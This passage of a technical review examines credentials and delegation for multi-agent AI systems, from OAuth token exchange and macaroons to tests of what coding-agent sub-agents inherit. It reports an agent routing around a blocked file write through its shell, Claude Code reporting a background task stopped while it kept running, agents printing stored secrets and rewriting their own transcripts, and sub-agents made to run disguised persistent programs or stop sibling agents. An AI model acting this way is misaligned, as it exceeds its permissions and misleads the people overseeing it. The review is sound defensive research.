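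The same rule affects the Red Hat policy engine described earlier, which allows only the permissions that every actor in the chain holds. An identity service could apply that policy when it sets the scope of a new token, but a payments system that follows RFC 8693 could not apply it by reading the nested names.

### Making a stolen token less useful

A sender-constrained token, unlike a bearer token, requires the sender to prove that it holds a particular private key. The identity service ties the token to the agent's public key when issuing it, and the agent proves that it holds the matching private key when it makes a request. The private key never has to leave the agent's software.

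An agent can provide this proof through mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. But in many systems the agent connects to a proxy or gateway, which opens a separate connection to the service, so the service may not receive the agent's certificate.

The agent can instead sign each request. Kasselman and colleagues describe a proof that the agent signs for a specific message. The proof includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agent's identity token. An attacker might copy and resend a proof, so the service should accept each identifier only once and only for a short time.

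Suppose an attacker finds the payment agent's token in a log file. The attacker can send payments until the token expires at 10:02 if it is a bearer token, but also needs the private key if it is sender-constrained. A static API key leaked the same way might work for months.

None of this helps against prompt injection, because the agent's own software supplies a valid token and proof. An attacker who takes over the machine may also be able to use the private key, although hardware storage makes the key harder to copy.

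*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) recommends sender-constrained tokens but notes that bearer tokens are still the most widely deployed type.

A related proposal limits what a thief could do with a token found inside a service. The payments system may consist of many small programs that pass the agent's access token from one to the next. An attacker who finds the token in a crash report could use it to start a new payment for a larger amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is tied to the details of one transaction and fails if anyone changes them. This would protect a genuine payment from changes inside the system, but it would not stop the false invoice, because the attacker's bank account would already be among the details when the transaction token was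 issued.

### Why a service must not pass a token on

The audience field protects a token only if services check it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token that does not identify it as the intended recipient. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server, and it "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client." The protocol's November 2025 revision already banned passing tokens through. It also required clients to name the target server in every token request, even if the authorization server does not support this.

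Suppose the accounting system's tool server forwards the payment agent's token to the payments system, and both accept it. An attacker who breaks into the accounting server can collect tokens there and use them to send money. If each token has only one audience, tokens stolen from the accounting server won't work at the payments system. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives this risk as one reason for its ban on forwarding tokens. It adds that the second service may wrongly assume the first has already checked the token, and that its log may show the wrong source for the request.

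The ban does less to stop agents from inheriting one another's credentials. If the coordinator gives the reader agent a token addressed to the payments server, the server accepts it because the audience is correct. The server could detect the substitution if the token were sender-constrained and the reader agent did not have the coordinator's key.

Authorization was also optional in the November 2025 revision. Tool servers that communicate with a client through a direct local channel were supposed to take their credentials from their environment, meaning the settings and secrets available to programs on that machine. Agents on one laptop could easily end up sharing credentials.

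The protocol's scope rules can also give an agent more permissions than it needs. If a server does not specify which scopes a request requires, the client should ask for all the scopes on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but whether it does depends on how carefully the server's operator wrote it. A client can request more scopes later. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision clarifies that the client should then keep the scopes it has already requested. This prevents a long task from failing halfway through, but it also allows an agent's token to gain permissions as the task continues.

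### Signed records of each delegation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who did not write *VERA*, object in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the nested `act` field leaves out three things. It identifies the agents but not the limits set at each hop, so the payments system can't determine from the final scope whether an earlier agent narrowed or widened it. Only the identity service writes the field, so there is no independent evidence that the coordinator agreed to the delegation. There is also no procedure for pausing a delegation to ask the user.

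The proposed design adds a list of delegation records to the token. A full record of the coordinator's delegation to the payment agent would contain both agents' identifiers, the time, the three permissions, and signatures from the coordinator and the identity service. The design also requires attenuation, which RFC 8693 does not. The identity service can require the user's approval, for example when an agent delegates to an unfamiliar agent or requests a high-risk operation.

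But much of this is optional. Liu and colleagues require the two identifiers, the time and the identity service's signature. They only recommend the coordinator's signature, and they make the fields for scope and detailed policy optional. A valid record can therefore omit both the limits at that hop and the coordinator's confirmation, even though they criticize `act` for omitting both.

The coordinator's signature would help if an attacker took over the identity service, because the attacker could not forge it without the coordinator's private key. However, the attacker could issue a record with no coordinator signature, so the payments system would have to reject any record without that signature. It would also need to get the coordinator's public key from a trustworthy source, because a compromised identity service could supply a false one.

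The signature proves less if the attacker controls the coordinator. The coordinator's software would sign the attacker's delegation like any other, and the record would correctly show that the coordinator had authorized it. Asking the manager for approval might stop an unusual delegation, but it would be less likely to stop the false invoice, because the manager would be approving the payment agent's involvement and not a particular bank account.

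The current design also covers only simple chains. Liu and colleagues leave cases where two delegation paths meet at one agent, as in the *VERA* example, to future extensions. Their draft is an individual submission dated 6 June 2026 and expires on 8 December 2026.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 does not define how services should preserve and validate a delegation path over several exchanges, and proposes six alternative profiles for doing so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token. Both proposals treat the nested `act` field as inadequate for long chains, but they offer different replacements, so a company that builds on one now may have to change its system later.

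### Costs and gaps

#### Short-lived agents

An organisation may create agents for each chat channel, software project or task. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) points out that the person who creates an agent is usually not the person allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use. As a result, Carleton writes, all the agents in an installation share one credential in practice instead of getting their own. Carleton gives no figures for this. The draft is an exploratory proposal by an Anthropic employee and does not represent the company's position.

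Carleton proposes that an administrator approve the agent platform once instead of registering every agent. The platform then signs a statement containing each agent's identifier and properties, such as its group or role. A service's authorization server must accept a previously unknown agent if an approved platform has signed a statement for it, and the service uses the agent's properties to decide what the agent may do.

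This would give each agent its own name in the logs with little administrative work, but it would not necessarily limit what each agent could do. If the reader and payment agents both had the role "invoice processing," and that role included sending payments, the reader agent could still send money. Giving the two agents different permissions would require separate roles or a rule for each agent.

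The design also makes the platform more important to protect, because an attacker who controlled its signing key could invent new agents. Carleton requires a separate issuer for each customer, which should limit how far such an attack spreads. The signed statements are bearer credentials, and Carleton has not settled how to add proof of possession of a private key. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it does not yet handle the manager's delegation in the invoice workflow.

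To remove an agent, the platform only has to stop signing statements for it. The agent keeps its access until its last statement and last access token expire. With a 5-minute statement and a 10-minute access token, that could take up to 15 minutes.

#### Dependence on the identity service

If every agent gets a separate token for each service, the invoice workflow requires six exchanges. The coordinator needs one token to call the reader agent and another to call the payment agent. The reader agent needs tokens for email and accounting, and the payment agent needs tokens for accounting and payments. Passing the manager's token down the chain would require none of these exchanges.

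The number rises if tokens expire during the job. If the identity service fails, agents can keep working only until their current tokens expire, so the short lifetimes that limit an attacker also make an outage more disruptive. An attacker who takes over the identity service could issue tokens in any agent's name. Some token formats reduce the dependence on this service by letting an agent narrow a token without contacting a server.

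#### Other organisations

Suppose the payments system belongs to an outside bank with its own authorization server. In Schwenkschuster and colleagues' design, the payment agent first requests a grant, addressed to the bank's server, from its own company's identity service. The agent presents the grant to the bank's server, which verifies the company's signature and issues a token for the payments system. The bank must already trust the company's identity service and have its public key.

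Both servers may add, change or remove information. For instance, the company and the bank may use different names for the manager, and the company may leave out details for privacy. The design does not specify a format for the information that crosses the boundary, so the bank may never learn which agents were involved. Liu and colleagues recommend their delegation records to carry this information.

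The grant is a bearer token, so someone who steals it may be able to use it to get access at the bank. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making it short-lived, limiting it to one use, and requiring the client to authenticate. They also advise the bank not to issue refresh tokens, which could let the agent keep getting new access tokens after the manager had logged out or the company had revoked the agent's access. Their draft is the closest to becoming a standard of the 2026 drafts discussed here. By October, it had reached the IETF's final editing queue as a proposed standard.

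#### Services that accept only a static key

Some services accept only a static API key. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys unsuitable for agents because they do not convey an identity, are not tied to a private key, and usually last a long time. Kasselman and colleagues do allow an agent to exchange its main credential for one that an older system can accept. But if that system accepts only one fixed key with broad permissions, every agent that receives the key has all its permissions.

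A company could instead keep the key in a gateway. The payment agent would present its own short-lived token, which the gateway would check before using the key to make the payment. The gateway could refuse the reader agent and record which agent made each request. But the payments system would still receive only the key, so anyone who stole the key from the gateway could bypass these checks.

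## Prototype tests of tokens that can only be narrowed

Token exchange needs a working identity service for every delegation. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens avoid this by letting an agent narrow a token's permissions itself before passing it on, and the next agent cannot widen them. Several prototypes apply these ideas to AI agents. Tests of these prototypes mostly measure speed and whether the software refuses requests outside a token's limits.

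### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Only someone with the key can compute this value, and the key can't be recovered from it.

Suppose the payments system issues a macaroon to the coordinator. It keeps a root key K and computes two values, using the result of the first step as the key for the second:

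S₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

S₁ = HMAC(S₀, "operation = send payment")

The coordinator receives the identifier, the caveat and S₁. To limit the payment agent to smaller payments, it adds a caveat of its own:

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, "amount ≤ 5,000")

It then gives the payment agent the identifier, both caveats and S₂, but keeps S₁. The payment agent can use S₂ to add more caveats. It can't remove the amount limit, because producing a valid signature without that limit requires S₁. When a request arrives, the payments system recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the signature, and checks the request against every caveat.

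A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the coordinator could require a supplier-records service to approve the bank account. The payment agent would get a short-lived proof from that service and present it with the payment request. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the service can add caveats to its proof, so it could name the one account it had approved. This would stop payment of the false invoice, unless the service took its account numbers from the invoices.

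A service needs K to verify a macaroon, and anyone with K can also make one with any caveats or none. This does no harm if the payments system alone verifies its macaroons, since it already controls payments. But if the payments and accounting systems share K so that both can verify the same token, an attacker who breaks into the accounting system can forge tokens for the payments system. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this weakness in return for speed. On their test server, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458.

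Narrowing by the holder also brings back the problem of the powerful coordinator. In the example, the coordinator's own macaroon lets it send payments of any size. Token exchange can avoid this by giving the coordinator a token that only the payment agent will accept. Macaroons can avoid it only if the payments system adds a caveat that the coordinator can't satisfy, such as requiring proof that the sender holds the payment agent's private key.

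### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

Public-key signatures solve the forgery problem because a service can check a signature with the public key but can't make one without the private key. Birgisson and colleagues outlined a version of macaroons that uses these signatures. The delegating party creates a new key pair, signs the public key together with the restrictions, and gives the private key to the recipient, who can then sign the next delegation.

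Biscuit is a token format with a similar chain of signed blocks. A holder can append a block but can't alter or remove earlier ones. The restrictions are rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and the verifier evaluates the rules in all the blocks together.

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built the Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit. The protocol adds a way to look up agents' public keys, rules for carrying the tokens in common agent protocols, and an optional final block that records the result of the work. Prakash argues that macaroon caveats are too simple for time limits, budgets or limits on a tool's inputs. However, Birgisson and colleagues' examples include expiry times and numeric ranges, and they let each service define its own caveats. Biscuit's clearer advantage is that a service can verify tokens without being able to forge them.

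Prakash illustrates the protocol with a research task in which authority shrinks at each hop:

| Block | Signer | Recipient | Tools | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Root authority | Orchestrator | All, with permission to delegate | $5.00 |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Research analyst | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| 2 | Research analyst | Temporary agent | Search | $0.10 |
| 3 | Temporary agent | None (records the result) | None | $0.03 spent |

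An attacker who controls the temporary agent can search but not browse. If the attacker appends a block that grants browsing, verification fails because block 2 permits only searching. Block 0 also limits the chain to three delegations, and each delegation block must state a purpose.

The temporary agent's identifier is its public key, so nobody has to register it, which suits agents that exist for only a few minutes. But the research analyst, the agent that starts it, generates the key pair and could keep a copy of the private key. If an attacker controlled the research analyst, a valid signature made with the temporary agent's key would not prove which of the two agents had acted.

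The identity service also takes no part in these delegations, so it can't refuse or log them. The record is in the token, so an investigator would have to get a copy from an agent or service that received it. The final block is less reliable than the rest because the agent that did the work writes it. Another party can countersign the result, but Prakash makes this optional.

#### The comparison with token exchange

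The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, defines a nested `act` field that can hold the whole delegation chain. Prakash's claim that token exchange "produces a new token with no record of the original authorization chain" is therefore true of exchanges that result in impersonation, but not of every exchange. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, credit the standard with providing a traceable delegation record. Prasad and colleagues make the narrower and fairer criticism that the standard does not specify how to validate the chain.

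In AIP, unlike in a standard token exchange, each delegating agent signs its own delegation, and the token shows the limits at every hop. Prakash is right that under ordinary OAuth only the authorization server can narrow a token.

#### Speed and size

In Prakash's tests, each delegation added about 340 to 380 bytes to the token. A token with five delegations was less than 2.5 kilobytes, well within the usual 8-kilobyte limit for the part of a web request that carries it. Verifying it took 0.447 milliseconds in the Python version and 0.745 milliseconds in the Rust version.

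Prakash also ran a two-agent task 10 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The task took 2,749 milliseconds on average. Creating, delegating and verifying the token took 2.35 milliseconds of that, or 0.086%, so the cryptography took very little time compared with the model. All the services ran on one laptop, so the test did not measure how the protocol performs across a real network or under heavy load.

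#### The 600 attacks

Prakash reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, while plain signed tokens rejected 67%. The test consisted of six attacks, each repeated 100 times:

| Attempt | AIP | Plain signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the granted scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate beyond the permitted depth | Rejected | Accepted |
| Use a token that expired 60 seconds ago | Rejected | Rejected |
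| Check a token against an unrelated key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate without stating a purpose | Rejected | Accepted |
| Alter a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |

Each attack had the same outcome in all 100 repetitions, so the 67% for plain tokens means they rejected four of the six attacks. If the test had included only those four, both kinds of token would have scored 100%.

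Plain tokens failed the other two because they have no standard rule on depth or purpose, although a developer could add fields for both and check them. The purpose rule is also weak protection. AIP requires only that the text not be empty, so a compromised agent could write "routine invoice processing" and pass the check.

The results show that the software follows its own rules in these six cases, which matters because a mistake in the verifier would make the cryptography useless. They do not show how well AIP would withstand an attacker who looks for cases the developer missed. For example, the test did not include tokens with rules complex enough to overload the verifier, a risk Prakash discusses separately.

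It also did not include an attack on the web domain where an organisation publishes its agents' public keys. Prakash argues that a signature inside the published document would expose a forgery, because the attacker lacks the agent's private key. But the key for checking that signature is in the same document. An attacker who controls the domain could replace both, and only a verifier that had stored the old key would detect the change.

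Two other attacks remain possible by design. One is misuse within the granted scope, as with the false invoice. Prakash says a token cannot prevent such misuse.

The other is the use of a stolen token before it expires. An AIP token names its recipient, but Prakash concedes that the token alone does not stop a thief from replaying it, and relies on the network connection to prevent this. The protocol's first version relies on lifetimes of under an hour instead of revocation. At 2 requests a second, a thief could make up to 7,200 requests in an hour.

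### Budgets shared by several agents

AIP's budgets are a weaker limit on spending than the example suggests. The orchestrator could give 20 analysts $0.50 each, $10.00 in total, and every token would be valid because $0.50 is less than $5.00. Even a single token does not cap total spending, because the verifier checks only that the stated budget is not negative. Prakash leaves it to the software running the agents to add up what they spend.

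Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain why narrowing tokens can't prevent agents from overspending a shared budget. Two agents may both hold valid tokens when only enough money remains for one payment. If they can't communicate, neither knows whether the other has spent it. A system can either make them check with a common authority before spending or divide the money in advance, so that no other agent can spend one agent's share.

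Even when the money is divided among agents, they can still exceed their limit if messages get lost. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator has permission to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's unused payment to B. B makes that payment too, and then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments with permission for two.

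Zhu and Wang's system therefore keeps a payment with an unknown outcome charged against the budget until there is proof that it succeeded or failed. They checked small versions of the system with software that explores the possible orders of events, and crashed processes during simulated payments. Total spending stayed within the budget in every case they tested. The same tests caught a faulty version that refunded payments after a timeout.

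This guarantee requires every payment to go through a trusted gateway that can establish whether the payment happened. If nobody can find out, the system may have to write off part of the budget permanently. But unlike a shorter list of permissions, a cap on total spending would limit the loss from the false invoice.

### A broker that issues narrower tokens

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company VotalAI sells an access-control product for agents, built a broker that combines attenuation with separate identities. To delegate a task, an agent asks the broker for a narrower token for the next agent. The broker ties the new token to the recipient's identity and checks every tool call against that token. The tokens resemble macaroons, but the tools don't need the signing secret, which only the broker holds.

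Dantuluri and Sundi measured what a compromised sub-agent could reach in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, each with 8,100 possible combinations of tools and resources. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

The size of this difference follows from the setup, because the shared token covered everything by definition and the narrower tokens covered only the assigned subtask. Adding more unused tools would have increased the ratio without improving the broker. As Dantuluri and Sundi point out, it is more meaningful that the sub-agent's access depended on its task, not on the size of the system.

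That result concerns direct reach, and an equally narrow shared token would also have given 1.5. The separate identity mattered in another of their tests, in which an attacker stole a token and presented it from a different program. The broker rejected the token because the program's identity did not match. The stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so this protection depends on how well the system identifies programs.

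The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a revoked one, and rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. Like AIP's 600 attempts, these tests mainly check that the software follows its rules. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing a valid signature at random, even in 200,000 attempts.

Dantuluri and Sundi list the confused deputy among the threats the broker blocks. The broker can stop a manipulated agent from doing something its token doesn't allow, but it can't stop the agent from paying the false invoice.

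### Signed outputs and delegation records

These tokens show what an agent may do, but usually not what it produced. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, address this with signed records for investigators. The organisation's agent software signs a hash of each output with a key that the language model cannot access. A second set of signatures links each agent to the one that delegated to it.

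They compared three ways to make this link. The first is a signed linked list, in which the downstream organisation signs a record containing a hash of the upstream agent's record. The second uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all earlier records into one value. In the third, both organisations sign the delegation.

The designs offer different protection if an attacker steals the downstream organisation's key. Suppose an outside firm runs the reader agent. An attacker with the firm's key could create a record falsely stating that the company's payroll agent had delegated work to the reader agent. The linked list and the Merkle tree would both accept this record because neither requires the company's signature, but the co-signed design would reject it.

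Liu and Yu made 27,000 invalid sets of records, for example by removing an agent from the middle of a chain, and the software rejected all of them. They say this tests whether the implementation follows the design, not how strong the cryptography is.

In another test, a parent agent delegated to a child agent, which called a tool and used a model on the same computer to write an answer. The task averaged 771 milliseconds without signed records and 813 with co-signed ones, over 30 runs of each. The linked list took 826 milliseconds even though it requires less work, so some of the difference is probably random variation. The software accepted all the valid records and, under the co-signed design, rejected a delegation signed only with the child's key.

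Liu and Yu then placed the two signing programs in separate Amazon data-centre zones. Creating a co-signed record took an average of 3.7 milliseconds over 1,000 runs, without the usual encryption of the network connection. Models take much longer than this to respond, which suggests that contacting another server need not slow agents much. The stronger reason to narrow tokens offline is that agents can keep delegating when the identity service is unavailable.

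The co-signed design has the opposite weakness, since a delegation fails if the upstream organisation can't sign it. It also assumes that the signing software is honest and that attackers can't register their own organisations. If all the agents belong to one company, Liu and Yu require only that company's signature, so the original invoice workflow would gain nothing from co-signing. The output record would help an investigator trace the false invoice to the reader agent's software but would not stop the payment.

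### Choosing the scope and controlling contact

Someone has to choose the limits that all of these tokens enforce. CAPMAS, a 2026 design by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, is meant to automate that choice. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task description and then puts them into macaroons. Zhou and Zhang add that this kind of selection may depend on a model. If the model matched "pay this week's invoices" with permission to change suppliers' bank details, the macaroon would correctly enforce a scope that was too broad.

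*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) controls which agents may contact one another. Each user registers their agents with a central service called the Provider and writes a contact policy for each. An agent must get a one-time key from the Provider before it can contact another agent. It uses the key to obtain an access token from the other agent, and must return to the Provider when the token expires.

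A contact policy limits what an agent can do through other agents, which narrowing its token does not. If the payment agent's policy excluded the reader agent, a compromised reader agent could not send instructions to the payment agent, although it could still record the false invoice.

SAGA also depends heavily on the Provider, which *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes as both the registry of agents and the system that enforces their contact policies. An attacker who took over the Provider could therefore let the reader agent contact agents that its owner had meant to keep out of reach.

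## What sub-agents inherit in current agent software

A coding agent edits a developer's files and runs commands on their computer. When it starts a sub-agent, the agent's own software sets what the sub-agent may do, and often passes on whatever access the parent had. The agent does not normally request a new credential from an identity service.

### A test of three coding agents

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code 2.1.289 from Anthropic, Codex CLI 0.160.0 from OpenAI and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 from Google. The study ran each product in a fresh, isolated container with no route to the internet, and in three permission modes. The default mode is the most cautious, the edits mode accepts file changes automatically, and the bypass mode skips most permission checks.

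To test inheritance, they replaced the model with a script that issued the tool calls, so that the results would show whether the software blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose to do. The script tried to write a file outside the workspace, the folder set aside for the task, once as a parent agent and once as its child. In all 45 runs, across nine combinations of product and mode, the parent and child were either both able to write there or both blocked.

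Scripted runs give the same result every time, so the 45 runs amount to nine observations, all about a single permission. They show no breach of attenuation, since no child gained anything its parent lacked. But each child kept everything its parent had, so an attacker who took over the child could write to the same places as one who took over the parent.

Each product limited the parent through a different part of its software. In the two stricter modes, Codex CLI relied on a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code relied on asking the user. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes outside the workspace, but its shell, the tool for running typed commands, did not. When a real model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Taking away a sub-agent's file-writing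 tool therefore does little to prevent it from writing files if it keeps an unrestricted shell.

#### Secrets

These products keep credentials in configuration files and in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. According to Li and colleagues, every sub-agent, tool program and tool server inherits them. A process could also read the environment variables of any other process under the same user account.

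They then asked a real model to read a secret stored this way. Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. All three products used the same model, and none had code to prevent the secret from being printed. Gemini CLI's better result depended on the model's behavior, which the product's instructions may have influenced.

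*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that many frameworks guide developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables. If the key to the payments system is stored there, the reader agent may be able to get it and send payments directly, even though its tool list contains no payment tool.

#### Sender labels and stopped tasks

When a sub-agent finishes, the software passes its report to the parent's model with a label naming the sender. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent write a false label into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a data format that kept the false label separate from the real one. In Codex CLI, the false label looked the same as a real one. Li and colleagues did not test whether the parent's model believed it. None of the products authenticated the sender,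 so a correctly displayed label is still weaker evidence of who sent the report than a signature would be.

The products also differed in how they stopped a background task, and each behaved the same way in all five runs. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Someone responding to an attack could therefore believe Claude Code had stopped a task that was still running with the user's permissions.

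In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts, which an investigator would use as a workflow trace.

All these results come from runs without a user present, on one model and on the named versions.

### Eleven coding agents compared by source code

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven systems, about four million lines in total. It uses July 2026 releases for most of them and, for Claude Code, a copy of the source that had circulated in March 2026. Reading source code reveals many more design differences than testing one permission, but it does not confirm that each rule holds when the software runs.

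Two of the eleven, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, have no sub-agents. Pi has none in its core program but comes with an example extension that adds them. The table shows what passes to a sub-agent in the other eight systems and in Pi's extension.

| System and version | What the child receives | What limits the child |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (March 2026 source) | A copy of the parent's context | Its own tool list. Background children cannot ask the user for approval |
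| Codex CLI 0.144.1 | The parent's sandbox and command rules, and all, some or none of its conversation | A filtered version of the parent's tools, and settings for its role |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | A separate tool registry for each run | The tool settings in its definition. The built-in general agent gets every registered tool |
| Mistral Vibe 2.19.1 | The parent's stored permissions, working notes and hooks (user-written checks), with a new configuration | Only a profile called "explore" can run as a child |
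| OpenHands 1.34.0 | A new event log | The tools, skills and permission mode in its definition |
| Hermes 0.18.2 | The parent's model provider and credentials, but not its conversation | Only tools the parent also has, minus six blocked ones |
| OpenCode 1.17.18 | The parent's prohibitions and its rules on folders outside the project | Its own permission rules, plus the inherited ones |
| OpenClaw 2026.6.11 | A new process and session | Tool settings for that session |
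| Pi 0.80.6, with the extension | A new process and a fresh context | A tool list set when it starts |

A sub-agent can inherit some of its parent's conversation, tools, rules and credentials without inheriting the others. Hermes passes on credentials but not the conversation. Pi starts a separate process, but its built-in tools still run with all the permissions of the user who started it. The comparison mentions credentials only for Hermes, so it has more information about which tools a sub-agent can call than about which keys it could find.

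Hermes and OpenCode have nearly opposite rules. Hermes gives a child only tools that its parent also has, which is attenuation applied to the tool list. In OpenCode, a child inherits only its parent's prohibitions, so if the parent may not edit payroll files, neither may the child. Everything else depends on the child's own rules, and by default OpenCode allows most actions inside the project. A rule that makes the parent ask before running a command is not a prohibition, so a child with looser rules might be able to run that command without asking.

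The source code helps explain the test results. A Codex CLI child starts with its parent's sandbox and command rules, so it should be able to write in the same places. In Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues found that a background sub-agent can't show the user an approval prompt, so any action that needs one fails. Li and colleagues could not have detected this difference between parent and child, because their tests ran without a user and the parent couldn't get approval either. In everyday use, a parent could get approval for a write that its background child could not make.

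### When access exceeds the role

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, compare a sub-agent's permissions with its job, which is a stricter test than comparing them with its parent's. In their model, a parent creates a child with four settings: a role, a list of capabilities such as starting or stopping other agents, a memory setting, and a lifespan. The memory setting gives the child all, part or none of the parent's memory. The role determines which tools and services the child should be able to use:

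Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here b is the sub-agent, ρ(b) is its role, and τ gives the resources authorized for that role. The formula requires the sub-agent's actual access to stay within that set. If a parent with 40 permissions starts a reader agent with the same 40, the parent obeys attenuation but breaks this rule, because the reader agent needs only 2 for its role.

In the model, a child's memory also must not exceed what its memory setting allows. An agent may stop only its own children, except for the main agent, which may stop any agent.

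Cai and colleagues examined three open-source systems, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. They ran their demonstrations on OpenClaw (reported as version 3.13), an assistant people use through messaging apps. They kept most of the default settings but turned on command-line access, which increased the possible damage.

OpenClaw gave sub-agents every tool except four for managing sessions. The remaining tools included the shell, file operations, web browsing and all installed plugins. OpenClaw also copied the parent's conversation history and tool settings to the sub-agent, and added the parent's authentication profiles as a fallback. Sub-agents inherited credentials in this way whatever their role.

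The demonstrations broke each of the three rules:

- **Resources:** A sub-agent whose starting prompt had nothing to do with running commands ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login.
- **Memory:** A sub-agent created to tell jokes about history followed an instruction that the user had given only to the main agent, and read out a file.
- **Stopping agents:** One sub-agent stopped another that the same parent had started, simply because a message told it to.

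Another demonstration showed that agents can act on outdated information. The main agent recorded a shared file as safe while a sub-agent was changing it, and neither learned what the other had done. For the same reason, if a user removes a malicious instruction from the main agent's memory, a sub-agent that has already copied the instruction may keep following it.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the core weaknesses with five other models from different companies, which supports their view that OpenClaw's design, not one particular model, causes them. They do not report how often the attacks succeed, so the demonstrations show only that OpenClaw permitted these actions.

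Hermes and Agent Zero did better on memory because they start each child from a prepared prompt instead of a copy of the conversation, but neither restricts a child's tools according to its role. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the two systems having fewer features, not to deliberate security design. That seems a little harsh on Hermes, because its code bars a child from gaining tools its parent lacks. But this rule doesn't take the child's role into account. Hermes also blocks children from using tools for such things as starting more sub-agents and writing to memory, but a child whose only job is to tell jokes could apparently still inherit a shell.

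They propose a central registry as a remedy. When a parent creates a child, the parent would register the tools the child's role requires. The list could not include anything the parent lacks and could not change later. Software outside the model would check each tool call against this list. They explain how this would have stopped the disguised program, but do not report building or testing the registry.

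### Libraries for building agents

Many companies build their own agents with software libraries. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a delegation scenario in LangGraph 1.2.10 and inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5. None of the three libraries had built-in authorization or delegation limits. Dantuluri and Sundi found some of the protections they were looking for in the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules.

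Anyone can check the named versions for the missing features. The finding is harder to apply to a particular company, because its developers may have added their own checks. It also provides little evidence about the coding agents above, because Barbaste and colleagues found that none of their eleven systems used a general-purpose agent framework such as LangGraph or AutoGen to run its agents.

### Changes since the studies

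Li and colleagues tested later versions of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI than the source-code study did, and inheritance was still present. They told the vendors about the forged labels, the unstopped process and a problem with resumed sessions. Cai and colleagues also reported their findings to the affected projects before publishing. Neither paper reports a fix.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that all sub-agents inherit their parent's mode when the parent uses bypass mode, the mode that accepts edits, or the mode in which a model approves actions. brewpirate's *Agents Overview*, an unofficial copy of the documentation, adds that a sub-agent cannot override bypass mode or the mode that accepts edits, and that its own mode setting has no effect when the parent uses the mode in which a model approves actions. A developer therefore can't run a parent in bypass mode and its reader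 sub-agent in a read-only mode.

The developer can still give the sub-agent fewer tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the parent's permissions "with additional tool restrictions." Two of them, Explore and Plan, have read-only tools and cannot use the tools for writing and editing files. This is compatible with the 45 test runs, which examined where a sub-agent could write, not whether a developer could remove its tools.

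Other products have changed more. In an earlier version of OpenHands, sub-agents shared their parent's event record, but by July 2026 each had its own. OpenClaw may have changed too. Cai and colleagues found that it copied the parent's whole conversation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe a new session for each sub-agent. OpenClaw's version numbers usually begin with the year, so "3.13" probably refers to a March release, about three months before the one in the source-code study. The two groups may also have examined different ways of starting a sub-agent.

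The Gemini CLI results now apply to fewer people. Google ended the service for consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, and is replacing it with Antigravity CLI, whose source code is not public. Business customers with the relevant licenses can still use Gemini CLI.

### The case for inheritance

Developers have good reasons to let sub-agents inherit permissions, and the simplest is that it takes little work. In Mistral Vibe, a single tool creates another agent inside the same program and waits for it to finish. Developers don't have to issue keys or register accounts for the sub-agent, which may exist for less than a minute.

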